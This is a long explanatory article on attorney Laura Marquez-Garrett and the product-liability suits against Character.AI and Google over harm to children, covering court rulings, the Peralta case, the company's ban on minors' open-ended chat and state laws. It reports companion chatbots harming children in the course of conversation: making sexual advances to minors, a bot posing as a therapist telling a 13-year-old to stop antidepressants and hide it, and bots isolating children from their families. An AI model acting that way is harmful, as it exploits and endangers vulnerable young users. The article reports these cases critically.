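# Laura Marquez-Garrett on holding AI companies liable for harm to children

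## Who Marquez-Garrett is and how the first Character.AI lawsuits began, 2022 to May 2025

Laura Marquez-Garrett is an American attorney who sues technology companies on behalf of families whose children have died or been harmed. Marquez-Garrett, who uses the pronoun "they", works at the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product-liability claims against social media companies. Since late 2024 the firm has also sued the makers of AI chatbots, first Character.AI, together with Google, and later OpenAI. In interviews, Marquez-Garrett argues that a chatbot is a product, and that the companies released theirs to minors without adequate testing or warning and should pay for the harm.

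After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2002, Marquez-Garrett spent twenty years at large firms, mostly on the defence side, and specialised in electronic evidence. At their last firm, Lane Powell, they founded and led the electronic discovery group, according to a speaker biography from Mass Torts Made Perfect, a conference for plaintiffs' lawyers. (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.) The specialty suits their current work, because chat logs, safety tests and internal warnings are mostly on the defendant's servers. They moved to the Social Media Victims Law Center in January 2022 and have since filed more than 1,200 complaints against technology companies, according to the firm's current biography, *Laura Marquez-Garrett*. An older version, Seton Hall Law School's *Laura Marquez-Garrett*, puts the figure at more than 600. Most of these suits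 concern social media, and a complaint only opens a case, so the number is little evidence of success.

### Character.AI and its tie to Google

Character.AI is an app for conversing, by text or voice, with AI "Characters". It is a companion chatbot, a type of system that companies build to hold personal and often emotional conversations as a friend, partner or fictional figure would. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR story, reports that users have made millions of Characters, some imitating celebrities and others parents, girlfriends or therapists. The basic app is free, and a premium version costs $9.99 a month. The app was rated for ages twelve and up until August 2024.

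Much of the company's public history comes from the plaintiffs' pleadings, which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised in her *Order* (2025). According to the pleadings, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who developed LaMDA, a large language model (a system that generates text from patterns in its training data) built for open-ended dialogue. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November, formed Character Technologies, and launched the app about a year later. Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing and specialised chips in May 2023. In August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google took a non-exclusive licence to its model and rehired both founders along with several key employees.

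Google does not own Character.AI, and Google spokesman José Castañeda has said that the company "never had a role in designing or managing" the startup's model, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The plaintiffs argue that Google deliberately kept Character.AI separate so that it could get a risky product into the market without putting its own name on it.

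### Why the families sued over design

Product liability law holds makers and sellers legally responsible for injuries caused by defective products. In the United States it is mostly state law, so the details differ between Florida and Texas, but the main ideas are the same.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, present in every unit. A heater that tips over at a light touch is dangerous even if the factory assembled it perfectly. The plaintiffs' lawyers in Texas also argued, as is usual in such cases, that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it, whether or not a better design existed.

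Plaintiffs can bring either claim under strict liability, which requires no proof that the company was careless. They can also sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, but then they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. That is difficult in a suicide case because Florida law ordinarily imposes a duty to prevent a person's suicide only on someone who has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does.

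All of these claims also require proof of causation. In a failure-to-warn case, a parent who ignored the label or already knew of the danger cannot claim that the missing warning caused the harm. When a teenager has died by suicide, a defendant will look for other causes.

The families could have sued more directly over what the chatbots wrote, but two bodies of law make that risky. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects an online service from liability for material that somebody else supplied. For that reason, people who sue social media companies tend to challenge the design of the feed rather than the posts. The Texas families' lawyers argued in their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) that Section 230 does not protect Character.AI at all, because the company's own system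 generates the replies. User-made Characters complicate this argument a little, since a user writes the name and description, but the plaintiffs answer that even these depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

The First Amendment is the larger obstacle. It restricts government interference with speech, including court awards of damages for protected speech. American courts have repeatedly rejected suits that blamed a death on a video game or on Dungeons & Dragons books, and they generally decline to treat ideas and words as products. Character.AI's lawyers drew a parallel with a 1980s case in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, but a missing age check is much harder to describe as speech than a song is.

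### The Garcia and Texas complaints

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, filed the first suit in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14. SMVLC and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group led by Meetali Jain, represented her. The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

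Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and could not stop within a couple of months. He talked mostly to Characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically and sexually, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew to his room, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. His parents found him a real therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but did not know about Character.AI and attributed his problems to social media. According to Garcia, a Character urged him to "come home" to it in his last exchange. She sued for wrongful death, strict liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. In *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, the Tech Justice Law Project's press release on the filing, Bergman accused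 the developers of deliberately marketing a harmful product to children.

Garcia's side can present the therapist's mistake as evidence of how well the app hid the danger from adults, but a defence lawyer could argue that it shows a professional believed at the time that something else was wrong.

The defendants moved to dismiss in January 2025. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case early because the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Character Technologies argued that Garcia wanted to impose liability for expression and would violate the rights of millions of users to receive it. Google denied any role in the death. Shazeer denied personal liability, and De Freitas suggested that he had been named as part of a "kitchen sink"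 approach. Garcia replied in March that a chatbot's outputs are "probabilistic computations" with no human speaker behind them, and that age checks and obscenity filters would not be speech in any case.

By then the same lawyers had filed a second suit, on 9 December 2024, in the Eastern District of Texas. Marquez-Garrett is among the counsel on the case. The plaintiffs were the parents of two children identified in court papers only by their initials: J.F., a boy of 17, and B.R., a girl of 11 who had first used the app at nine. The parents alleged that chatbots encouraged J.F. to harm himself, which he did, and turned him against his family and church. When he complained about limits on his screen time, he received a message expressing sympathy with children who kill their parents. The parents also alleged that B.R. encountered "hypersexualized content" that changed her behaviour. The lawyers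 said the chat logs they quoted were unedited. The families sought damages and a court order taking the app offline until the company fixed its defects.

Character.AI would not comment on the litigation but pointed to its separate model for teenagers, which was meant to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. The model was one of several safety changes the company made after the first suit. Google repeated that it and Character.AI were separate companies.

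The defendants in the Texas case asked for arbitration, a private procedure without judge or jury, arguing that the app's terms of service required it even of parents who had never signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). The families had tried to prevent this by disaffirming any such agreement in their complaint, as the law often allows minors to do. Judge Roy Payne nevertheless granted the request in April 2025 in a brief order without written reasons, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that one of the mothers later told US senators the company was holding her son to terms he had "supposedly signed when he was 15", with a liability cap of $100. In October 2025 one child's claims returned to court after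 an arbitrator found that they fell outside the clause, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Because of the arbitration, the Texas case produced no early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, and that question fell to Judge Conway in Florida.

### What the May 2025 ruling decided

Conway's order of 21 May 2025 let most of Garcia's suit go forward. Her central holding was that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas the app conveys. Florida's highest court had never defined "product" for this purpose, and courts elsewhere had disagreed about whether social media platforms were products. Conway relied in part on a Florida trial court's decision that the Lyft app was a product in a suit alleging that the app's design had distracted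 a driver.

She then classified Garcia's allegations about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as concerning content. The allegations about design concerned the lack of age verification, the lack of a reporting mechanism, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

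This works better for some of the defects than for others. A company can add an age check without changing any of the chatbot's words. The human mannerisms are harder because they consist partly of words. Garcia's examples included stuttering and sounds like "Uhm". Removing those would require the company to change the text, so a later court could well decide that this part of the claim is about expression.

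Conway held that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why they were apt. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't.

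The rest of the order is also more mixed than a simple win:

- **Duty of care.** Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that control over the app amounted to control over Sewell. She found a duty anyway, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Warnings.** Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers was enough.
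- **Google.** The claims survived on two theories: that Google supplied a component of the product, and that it knowingly assisted Character Technologies. Both rest on allegations about where the model came from and what Google's researchers had found.
- **Dismissed claims.** Conway threw out the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also dropped Alphabet from the case, at Garcia's request. The founders could renew their argument that a Florida court had no power over them.

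None of this establishes that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Conway had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in her favour, and Garcia needed only a plausible claim. The judge remarked that discovery might disprove the allegation that Google had received Sewell's data.

Many summaries left out these limits. The Associated Press story that ran as The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) had a headline about chatbots' own free speech rights, although its first sentence added "at least for now". The defendants' argument concerned users' rights, and Conway noted separately that a chatbot is not a person under the Bill of Rights. The title of the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) also described the rights as the chatbot's.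 A version of the AP story at the Free Speech Center wrongly reported that Conway found users have a right to receive the chatbots' "speech", a right she had called "purported".

Garcia's own lawyers overstated the ruling the most. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, says Judge Conway concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires. She did not, and she agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia had proposed comes from cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning. Character.AI's spokesperson described the ruling more accurately, telling Legal Newsline that the court had left some of the company's arguments undecided for now.

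The free-speech group FIRE called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Character Technologies sought permission for an immediate appeal. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that intermediate wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The Garcia case did not get far enough to test his warning, because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

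## The case Marquez-Garrett made against Character.AI in interviews, summer and autumn 2025

Marquez-Garrett set out much of their case against Character.AI in *When AI Hurts* (2025), a podcast episode they recorded with Bergman about two weeks after Judge Conway's ruling. The Social Media Victims Law Center published it on 9 July. The transcript repeats several passages and lists some lines under one speaker and later under the other, so it is not always clear who said what.

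Some of the reasoning came from the firm's social media cases. In Democracy Now!'s *Can't Look Away* (2025), a two-part broadcast on 4 April that did not discuss chatbots, Marquez-Garrett compared social media to tobacco and said the companies were using Section 230 to deny any duty to design a reasonably safe product for children. When the host asked what the companies' chief executives understood, Marquez-Garrett answered, "Everything. They know." Marquez-Garrett could support that with internal papers that whistleblowers had made public, such as a Facebook document linking one recommendation algorithm to up to 75% of inappropriate contact between adults and minors. Marquez-Garrett's case against Character.AI relied mostly on children's chat logs. Bergman said on the podcast that discovery would now let the firm learn how the system works.

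### Whether it helps to know that it is a bot

Marquez-Garrett argues that understanding that a chatbot is a machine doesn't keep a child safe from it. They describe children who tell the bot they know it is a machine and then ask why they love it. Marquez-Garrett blames the design of the app, which shows a typing bubble before each reply and has bots that send emojis, mention childhoods they never had and make deliberate typos.

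If Marquez-Garrett is right, labeling the Characters as fictional does not fix the defect. For example, "Nina", a New York teenager and one of the firm's later clients, plainly knew she was talking to bots. Before a suicide attempt, she wrote that "those ai bots made me feel loved", according to The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025).

Others have made similar points about design. Robbie Torney runs the AI programme at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that companion chatbots build attachment by describing feelings, validating the user and asking follow-up questions, and that they often claim to be real. Garcia (2025) said in her Senate testimony that the bots also build attachment by remembering earlier conversations.

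The typos are the weakest item because a language model learns from human writing, mistakes included, and can produce typos that nobody planned. The firm would need internal documents to show that the company wanted them. The typing bubble is easier to argue because it is part of the interface, and the company could remove it without changing the text of the conversation.

### Brain chemistry and dependence

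Marquez-Garrett also says that chatbots trigger dopamine, serotonin and oxytocin, the "love chemicals" that human relationships produce, even when a child knows the bot isn't human. They cited no study for this claim. In March 2025 Futurism described comprehensive research on how companion bots affect young people's brains as "next to nonexistent".

The psychologist Mitch Prinstein made a similar point in CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), a December *60 Minutes* story, saying that flattering chatbots exploit children's desire for a "dopamine, validating, reinforcing kind of relationship". Prinstein is a senior figure at the American Psychological Association and his opinion deserves some weight, but the story cites no measurements of children using chatbots. The oxytocin claim in particular is a guess based on an analogy with human relationships.

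The claim about dependence is more plausible. Marquez-Garrett says children start to compare their friends, who argue and let them down, with a bot that never does either. Torney likewise called companions a "frictionless alternative" to human relationships, and said adolescents are especially susceptible because their developing brains seek social validation and acceptance by their peers.

His figures show that exposure is common. In a nationally representative poll, 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly. Another survey found that only 37% of parents whose teenagers used AI knew about it. But Torney counts ChatGPT as a companion when people use it for emotional support, so the 72% may well include many teenagers who have never used an app like Character.AI. The poll also measured use, not addiction or injury.

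Common Sense Media also tested chatbots with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, using accounts that posed as teenagers. The most detailed results in Torney's testimony concern Meta AI, which offered appropriate crisis help in only about one in five conversations about suicide or self-harm. Tests like these can't show how months of use affect a real child.

For that, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time and compare them with similar teenagers who don't use companions. Lonely or anxious children may be more likely to start using a companion app, so some of their distress may have come before the chatbot. According to Futurism, a team at Google DeepMind warned in April 2024 that adolescents and people with loneliness or mental health conditions seemed to be at higher risk, and that the subject was badly understudied.

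### Products as predators

In the April broadcast, Marquez-Garrett had talked about human predators who used Instagram. One posed as a girl to get an explicit photo from a high-school football player, then threatened to send it to everyone the boy knew. Marquez-Garrett blamed Instagram for displaying his follower list, which made the threat credible.

Marquez-Garrett calls it sexual abuse when a chatbot draws a child into explicit conversation, even though no other person is involved, and said in July that "these products can be predators". Both lawyers argued that an adult who did the same would be committing a crime. According to Marquez-Garrett, a few parents had gone to the police, who said they could do nothing because the AI had never tried to meet the child, come to the house or make contact by video.

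Marquez-Garrett named no police force, so this is hard to check, but it is believable. Grooming laws apply to people and usually require some kind of intent. Prosecutors can't charge a chatbot, and to charge the company they would generally need to prove a guilty state of mind. Showing that a filter failed would not be enough.

Decent evidence suggests that the bots behaved as the families allege. When Futurism opened a decoy account listed as a minor's in March 2025, the app recommended a Character that made explicit advances without prompting. Juliana Peralta's mother, whose suit the firm filed that September, told CBS News that her daughter had sexual conversations with 10 to 20 bots and started none of them.

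The comparison with a human abuser does not extend to intent. Marquez-Garrett said that in some accounts several bots seemed to act "almost in concert", with one showering the child with affection while another made them feel guilty. But the Characters all run on the company's own technology, so they could easily behave alike without coordinating.

Strict liability doesn't require the families to prove there was a predator, so the argument matters more as a reason to change the criminal law than in a civil suit.

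Marquez-Garrett also complained that bots could pose as therapists with invented degrees and "nothing happens". The complaint was fair in July 2025 but is less so now. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies* (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026), the state's Board of Medicine is suing the company. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (Kentucky Attorney General, January 2026) names the founders as well as the company. Both are civil cases, so the gap in the criminal law remains.

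### Faulty brakes and stated ages

Marquez-Garrett compared Character.AI to a car. If the brakes fail "even 1 in 1,000 times", they said, the cars come off the market. Bergman had used a failure rate of one in ten earlier in the episode. Marquez-Garrett is right that a product can be defective even though it works for nearly everyone.

The brake comparison doesn't work as well as a measurement, because engineers can count brake failures but nobody has counted the children Character.AI has harmed. The app had more than 20 million monthly users, so one in 1,000 would be more than 20,000 people. CBS News counted at least six families suing in December 2025. Lawsuits surely undercount the harm, since many parents never see the chats, but nobody knows by how much.

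Character.AI's record looks worse if a failure means a harmful reply rather than an injury. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), researchers posing as children and teenagers spent 50 hours talking to the app's characters and logged more than 600 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. One bot posing as a therapist told a supposed 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her mother. The researchers work for an advocacy group and were looking for problems, so an ordinary child would probably run into fewer. Still, even a tenth of that rate would be alarming in an app that admits 13-year-olds.

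Federal regulators can order a carmaker to recall a car, but as of December 2025 no federal law governed the use or development of chatbots. The families were therefore asking judges to take the app off the market until the company fixed it.

To argue foreseeability, Marquez-Garrett pointed to the chats, where "over and over again, kids are saying how old they are". Sewell Setzer had told the bot his age too. The company could also tell without the chat logs that it had young users. Its terms allowed them from age 13, and Futurism, citing The Information, reported that its leaders had attributed a drop in traffic in 2023 to the start of the school year.

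A stated age means that the conversation already included this particular child's age when the bot made a sexual reply. Discovery would have had to establish whether any filter or employee ever used that information. Such a safeguard seems feasible. On 16 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, Gold reported in CNN's *More families sue Character.AI developer*. That doesn't prove that a startup could have built one in 2023.

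### Whether the companies released an untested product

The broadest accusation in these cases is that Google and Character.AI knowingly released an untested product and used the public, including children, as test subjects. Garcia's complaint called the product "dangerous and untested technology".

The accusation begins with Google's caution about Meena, an early chatbot by Shazeer and De Freitas. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Google had declined to release it because it needed more testing and its risks to the public were unclear. A former Google employee told CBS News that the two men knew their initial technology was potentially dangerous. Shazeer said on a podcast in 2023 that he had left Google for a startup because it "can move faster", and that the technology was ready now, "not in five years when we solve all the problems". On another podcast that year,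 he described the plan as "let's get it into users' hands, and see what happens".

These quotes are good evidence of haste, and a jury would probably dislike them, but they don't show that nobody tested the app. Google's objection was to Meena, and Character.AI released its own product in September 2022, so it had time to do some testing. Futurism asked the company many times how it had decided that the app was safe for minors and got no answer.

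Facebook, TikTok and Google had for years shown help lines to people who searched for terms related to suicide. The Washington Post reported that Character.AI added its first such pop-up around October 2024, roughly two years after launch, and announced it the day after Garcia sued.

Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology at Oxford, described a more basic problem to Futurism. He said neither the users nor the company knew what the experience was supposed to be. Without a defined purpose, it's hard to test whether a product does its job safely.

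No AI-specific federal law required safety tests before release, so the lawyers could not point to a testing rule that the company had broken. The accusation that it skipped tests therefore helps mainly with a negligence claim, where it is evidence of carelessness. It helps less with a design-defect claim, because a thoroughly tested product can still be defective.

Character.AI responds that it invests "tremendous resources" in safety and has outside experts review new features before release, according to CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. That statement covers its practice in September 2025 but not in 2022. Google again denied any role in the models and said it tests its own products rigorously. The families reply that Google supplied the money and infrastructure. In one of the later complaints, their lawyers called Google "effectively a co-creator,"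 as quoted in NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter’s Suicide* (2025).

### The three suits of September 2025

The firm filed three more suits on 15 and 16 September 2025, in federal courts in Colorado and New York. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes one complaint, which accuses the programmers of designing a product that would abuse children, marketing it to them as safe and walking away "a billion dollars richer".

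Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after less than three months on the app. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued over her death.

The second suit concerns Nina, whose mother thought she was using the bots for creative writing. The family alleges that bots playing characters from the Harry Potter books and elsewhere became sexual and possessive, and that one told Nina her mother was mistreating her. In December 2024, her mother read about Sewell's death and blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care. She has since recovered, according to the firm's press release (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025).

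"T.S.", a 13-year-old from another Colorado family, needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents vetted everything she installed and used Family Link, Google's parental-control service, but in August 2025 they found that she had been having obscene conversations on Character.AI.

The firm also alleged that the app's age rating in the Google Play store was fraudulent. This was a clever addition because it concerns Google's own store and doesn't depend on who built the chatbot. Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings, as Gold reported. Whose statement the rating was matters because a plaintiff alleging fraud normally has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false and that the plaintiff relied on it. But Google may have had reason to doubt the rating. The Information reported, according to Futurism, that Google threatened in 2023 to remove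 Character.AI from the store over sexual content.

Nina's mother has the strongest claim here, since she says she believed the app was suitable for children as young as 12. The claim fits Juliana's case poorly because the rating that mattered there seems to have been Apple's, and Apple is not a defendant.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots the same day, at which Garcia and other parents testified. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had asked executives from Meta and other companies to appear, but they declined, according to Tech Policy Press. On 22 September, Marquez-Garrett discussed the suits and the hearing in an interview for Scrolling 2 Death, *An Alarming Threat to Kids* (2025). The interview also covered why Google is a defendant, what lawmakers might do and how parents can protect their children. The episode notes include a request for parents to contact their senators, so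 by then the interviews were part of a campaign for legislation as well as publicity for the suits.

### How strong the Peralta case was

Juliana's main confidant was a bot called Hero, based on a video game character. CBS News read over 300 pages of their chats and found that she told it 55 times that she was feeling suicidal.

The design claim is strong. Her parents allege that the app never directed her to help, alerted an adult or stopped the conversation. Other companies already offered crisis messages, so a safer design clearly existed, and Character.AI could have added such a message without rewriting Hero's personality. The message might not have saved her, though, since CBS News staff who tried the newer pop-up in December 2025 could close it and keep chatting.

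Failure to warn is harder to argue, because Montoya had never heard of the app and so could not have read a warning on it. But Apple's store rated the app 12+ when Juliana downloaded it, so she didn't need a parent's approval. A higher rating might have triggered a request to her parents, even though they had never looked at the listing.

The most useful evidence of foreseeability again comes from Shazeer, who said in 2023 that many people used the app because they were "lonely or troubled" and needed someone to talk to. A company that knows this and admits 13-year-olds should expect some of them to mention suicide. The Garcia suit, filed almost a year after Juliana died, and the DeepMind warning both came too late to show that the company could have foreseen the risk to her.

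Causation is the hardest thing to prove, and a defence lawyer would use several details of Juliana's case. The Washington Post, which also saw the chats, reported that Hero told Juliana to stop when she mentioned suicide, suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt, and encouraged her to see the therapist her mother had found. Juliana died about a week before the appointment. She also felt left out by her friends, had suffered from mild anxiety and had posted about her mental health on Discord and TikTok.

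Her parents say Hero kept her talking to it when she needed a person. "We have to work through this together, you and I", it wrote after one of her messages about suicide. Montoya said confiding in it was no different from telling a wall. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that the right support at a critical moment can help someone survive. That makes it plausible that an alert to an adult would have helped.

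But courts are much more reluctant to impose liability for failing to rescue someone than for endangering them. The parents therefore also had to show that the app had made Juliana worse, by isolating her from her family or through the sexual conversations. Montoya attributes the sharp decline in her daughter's mental health to the app. She noticed that Juliana had become moodier and was on her phone a lot, but at the time she put it down to adolescence.

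Going through Juliana's notebooks with Montoya, Marquez-Garrett noticed similarities to Sewell's. Both children had repeatedly written "I will shift". The police took the phrase in Juliana's notebook to refer to moving one's consciousness into a desired reality. The firm says this suggests that both children believed they could join the world of their Characters. It might, and Juliana did discuss shifting with Hero. But people also discuss it on internet forums, so both children could have picked up the idea there.

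The defendants could also have blamed the parents. Anthony May, founder of the company Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise devices and apps. Montoya and Peralta had a fair reply, since they kept devices in the hallway at night and occasionally checked Juliana's apps.

No jury had heard any of this before the January 2026 settlement. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described it as an agreement in principle covering several suits. Law360's case page for the Peralta suit, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, also lists the settlement.

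## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and the call for binding rules, October 2025 to December 2026

About six weeks after the September suits, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats with its Characters. It had spent most of the previous year trying to make those chats safer.

### Safety changes before the ban

In December 2024, days after the Texas families sued, Character.AI moved teenagers to a separate language model. A spokesperson called the model "more conservative", and the company said its limits were stricter, particularly on romantic content, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. The company also announced a notification after an hour of use, more prominent disclaimers that the Characters aren't real, and the app's first parental controls, planned for early 2025. It attributed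 many of the bad replies to users trying to provoke them.

The company still relied on users to report their own age. It stopped anyone who failed the age gate from trying again, but a 12-year-old who entered an adult's birth date the first time would get the adult model. Teenagers who gave their real age weren't safe either, since Futurism's decoy account received explicit advances three months after the change.

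### The ban and its enforcement

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would end what it called open-ended chat, free conversation between a user and a Character, for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and reduce that limit over the following weeks, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company also promised a non-profit AI Safety Lab and age assurance, which means estimating or verifying users' ages, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). At first it would estimate a user's age from the type of Character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

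Minors can no longer have the private back-and-forth chats with Characters that the lawsuits were about. They can still use the app to make images, videos and stories with the Characters and to reread their old chats.

Some teenagers were upset by the ban. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* describes the company cutting access in stages in late November and cites a Wall Street Journal report on the anguish of young "power users". Their reaction fits Marquez-Garrett's claim about dependence, though teenagers would also complain about losing a game they liked.

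The best evidence on enforcement comes from Australia. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent questions to Character.AI and three other companion services in October 2025. It found that none of the four had meaningful age checks and that they relied mainly on users' stated ages. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users only in early 2026. According to eSafety's guide to the app, open-ended chat ended for under-18s on 25 November 2025, so for some weeks the ban in Australia seems to have depended on whatever birth date a child had entered.

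The regulator was harder on the other three services, which did not direct users to crisis support when they detected talk of self-harm. But its report mostly summarises what the companies said about themselves. Researchers could find out more by posing as teenagers, as ParentsTogether Action's researchers did before the ban, and trying to get past the new checks.

### Reactions to the ban

Marquez-Garrett doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the ban, and Bergman spoke for the firm. He said it was the "only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). He added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. His praise was generous, given that his firm had just accused the company's programmers of designing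 a product to abuse children. The two sides announced a settlement about ten weeks later, then issued a joint statement, quoted by ABC 17 News, about working together on youth safety.

The ban would have been of limited use to the families as evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a later safety fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they can use it to show that a fix was feasible if the company disputes that.

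Meetali Jain, Bergman's co-counsel, called the ban a good first step but told Bloomberg Law that it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", and that adults are susceptible to the same manipulation. She expects the next wave of suits to concern adults. She also complained that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing the bots might affect children who depended on them. In July, months before the ban, Marquez-Garrett had said on the Social Media Victims Law Center podcast that "these products are dangerous for everyone", though they thought children were at greater risk because their brains are still developing.

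Megan Garcia said the age checks were "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work. She told NBC News that the ban came "about three years too late"; the app had been on the market for roughly that long.

Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, viewed the ban as self-regulation working as it should. She compared it to the age ratings that the film and video-game industries apply to their own products, and said the First Amendment encourages companies to choose their audience in this way.

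No law required the ban, but by then five families were suing, the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven chatbot companies, and two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors. Farley said that other companies might add age checks in response to government probes and the outcry over the lawsuits. The ban is therefore weak evidence that companies will act without that pressure.

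Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wanted the law to impose the same limit on every AI company. In Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), he said that companies such as Instagram had made similar promises under pressure and usually failed to keep them. Meta has since blocked teenagers from using its AI characters too, but only until it finishes a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant.

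### What Marquez-Garrett asks of lawmakers and parents

On the July podcast, Marquez-Garrett said that a Florida court had called the app a product and that regulators and legislators should "treat it accordingly", but did not name a bill. Together with Marquez-Garrett's comparison to cars with faulty brakes, this suggests that they want companies to pay for defects and somebody to have the power to pull a dangerous chatbot from the market.

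Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, told Tulfo and Liu (2026), in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, that AI companies should have to make sure their products are safe before release and recall them when they aren't. She conceded that recalls would be difficult to enact.

Marquez-Garrett asked parents to get involved and to be "more vigilant than ever", but also gave a good reason to doubt that vigilance is enough. While Marquez-Garrett was away, their children used an Oculus virtual-reality headset on a playdate. The family had a rule against social media, but the other parent didn't realise that the headset counted. One of the children, aged nine, saw more bullying in ten minutes than in his whole life before, and Marquez-Garrett said, "I couldn't have prevented that".

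### State laws

States have moved faster than Congress. Since 2025, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, and more than half of those states have enacted at least one, according to Tulfo and Liu.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Companies must also detect signs of suicidal thinking, direct the user to help and filter out sexually explicit material for minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't require companies to test a chatbot before releasing it. Its rule on suicidal thinking would have applied to Juliana Peralta's chats, although a company might satisfy that rule with a message that a child can close.

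Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the findings of *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, the Washington State Legislature comes close to Marquez-Garrett's argument, warning that companion chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors and lead to emotional dependency. The law requires disclosure and bars sexually explicit or harmful content. OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026) reported in March that the bill also called for hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI and for systems to detect suicidal thoughts.

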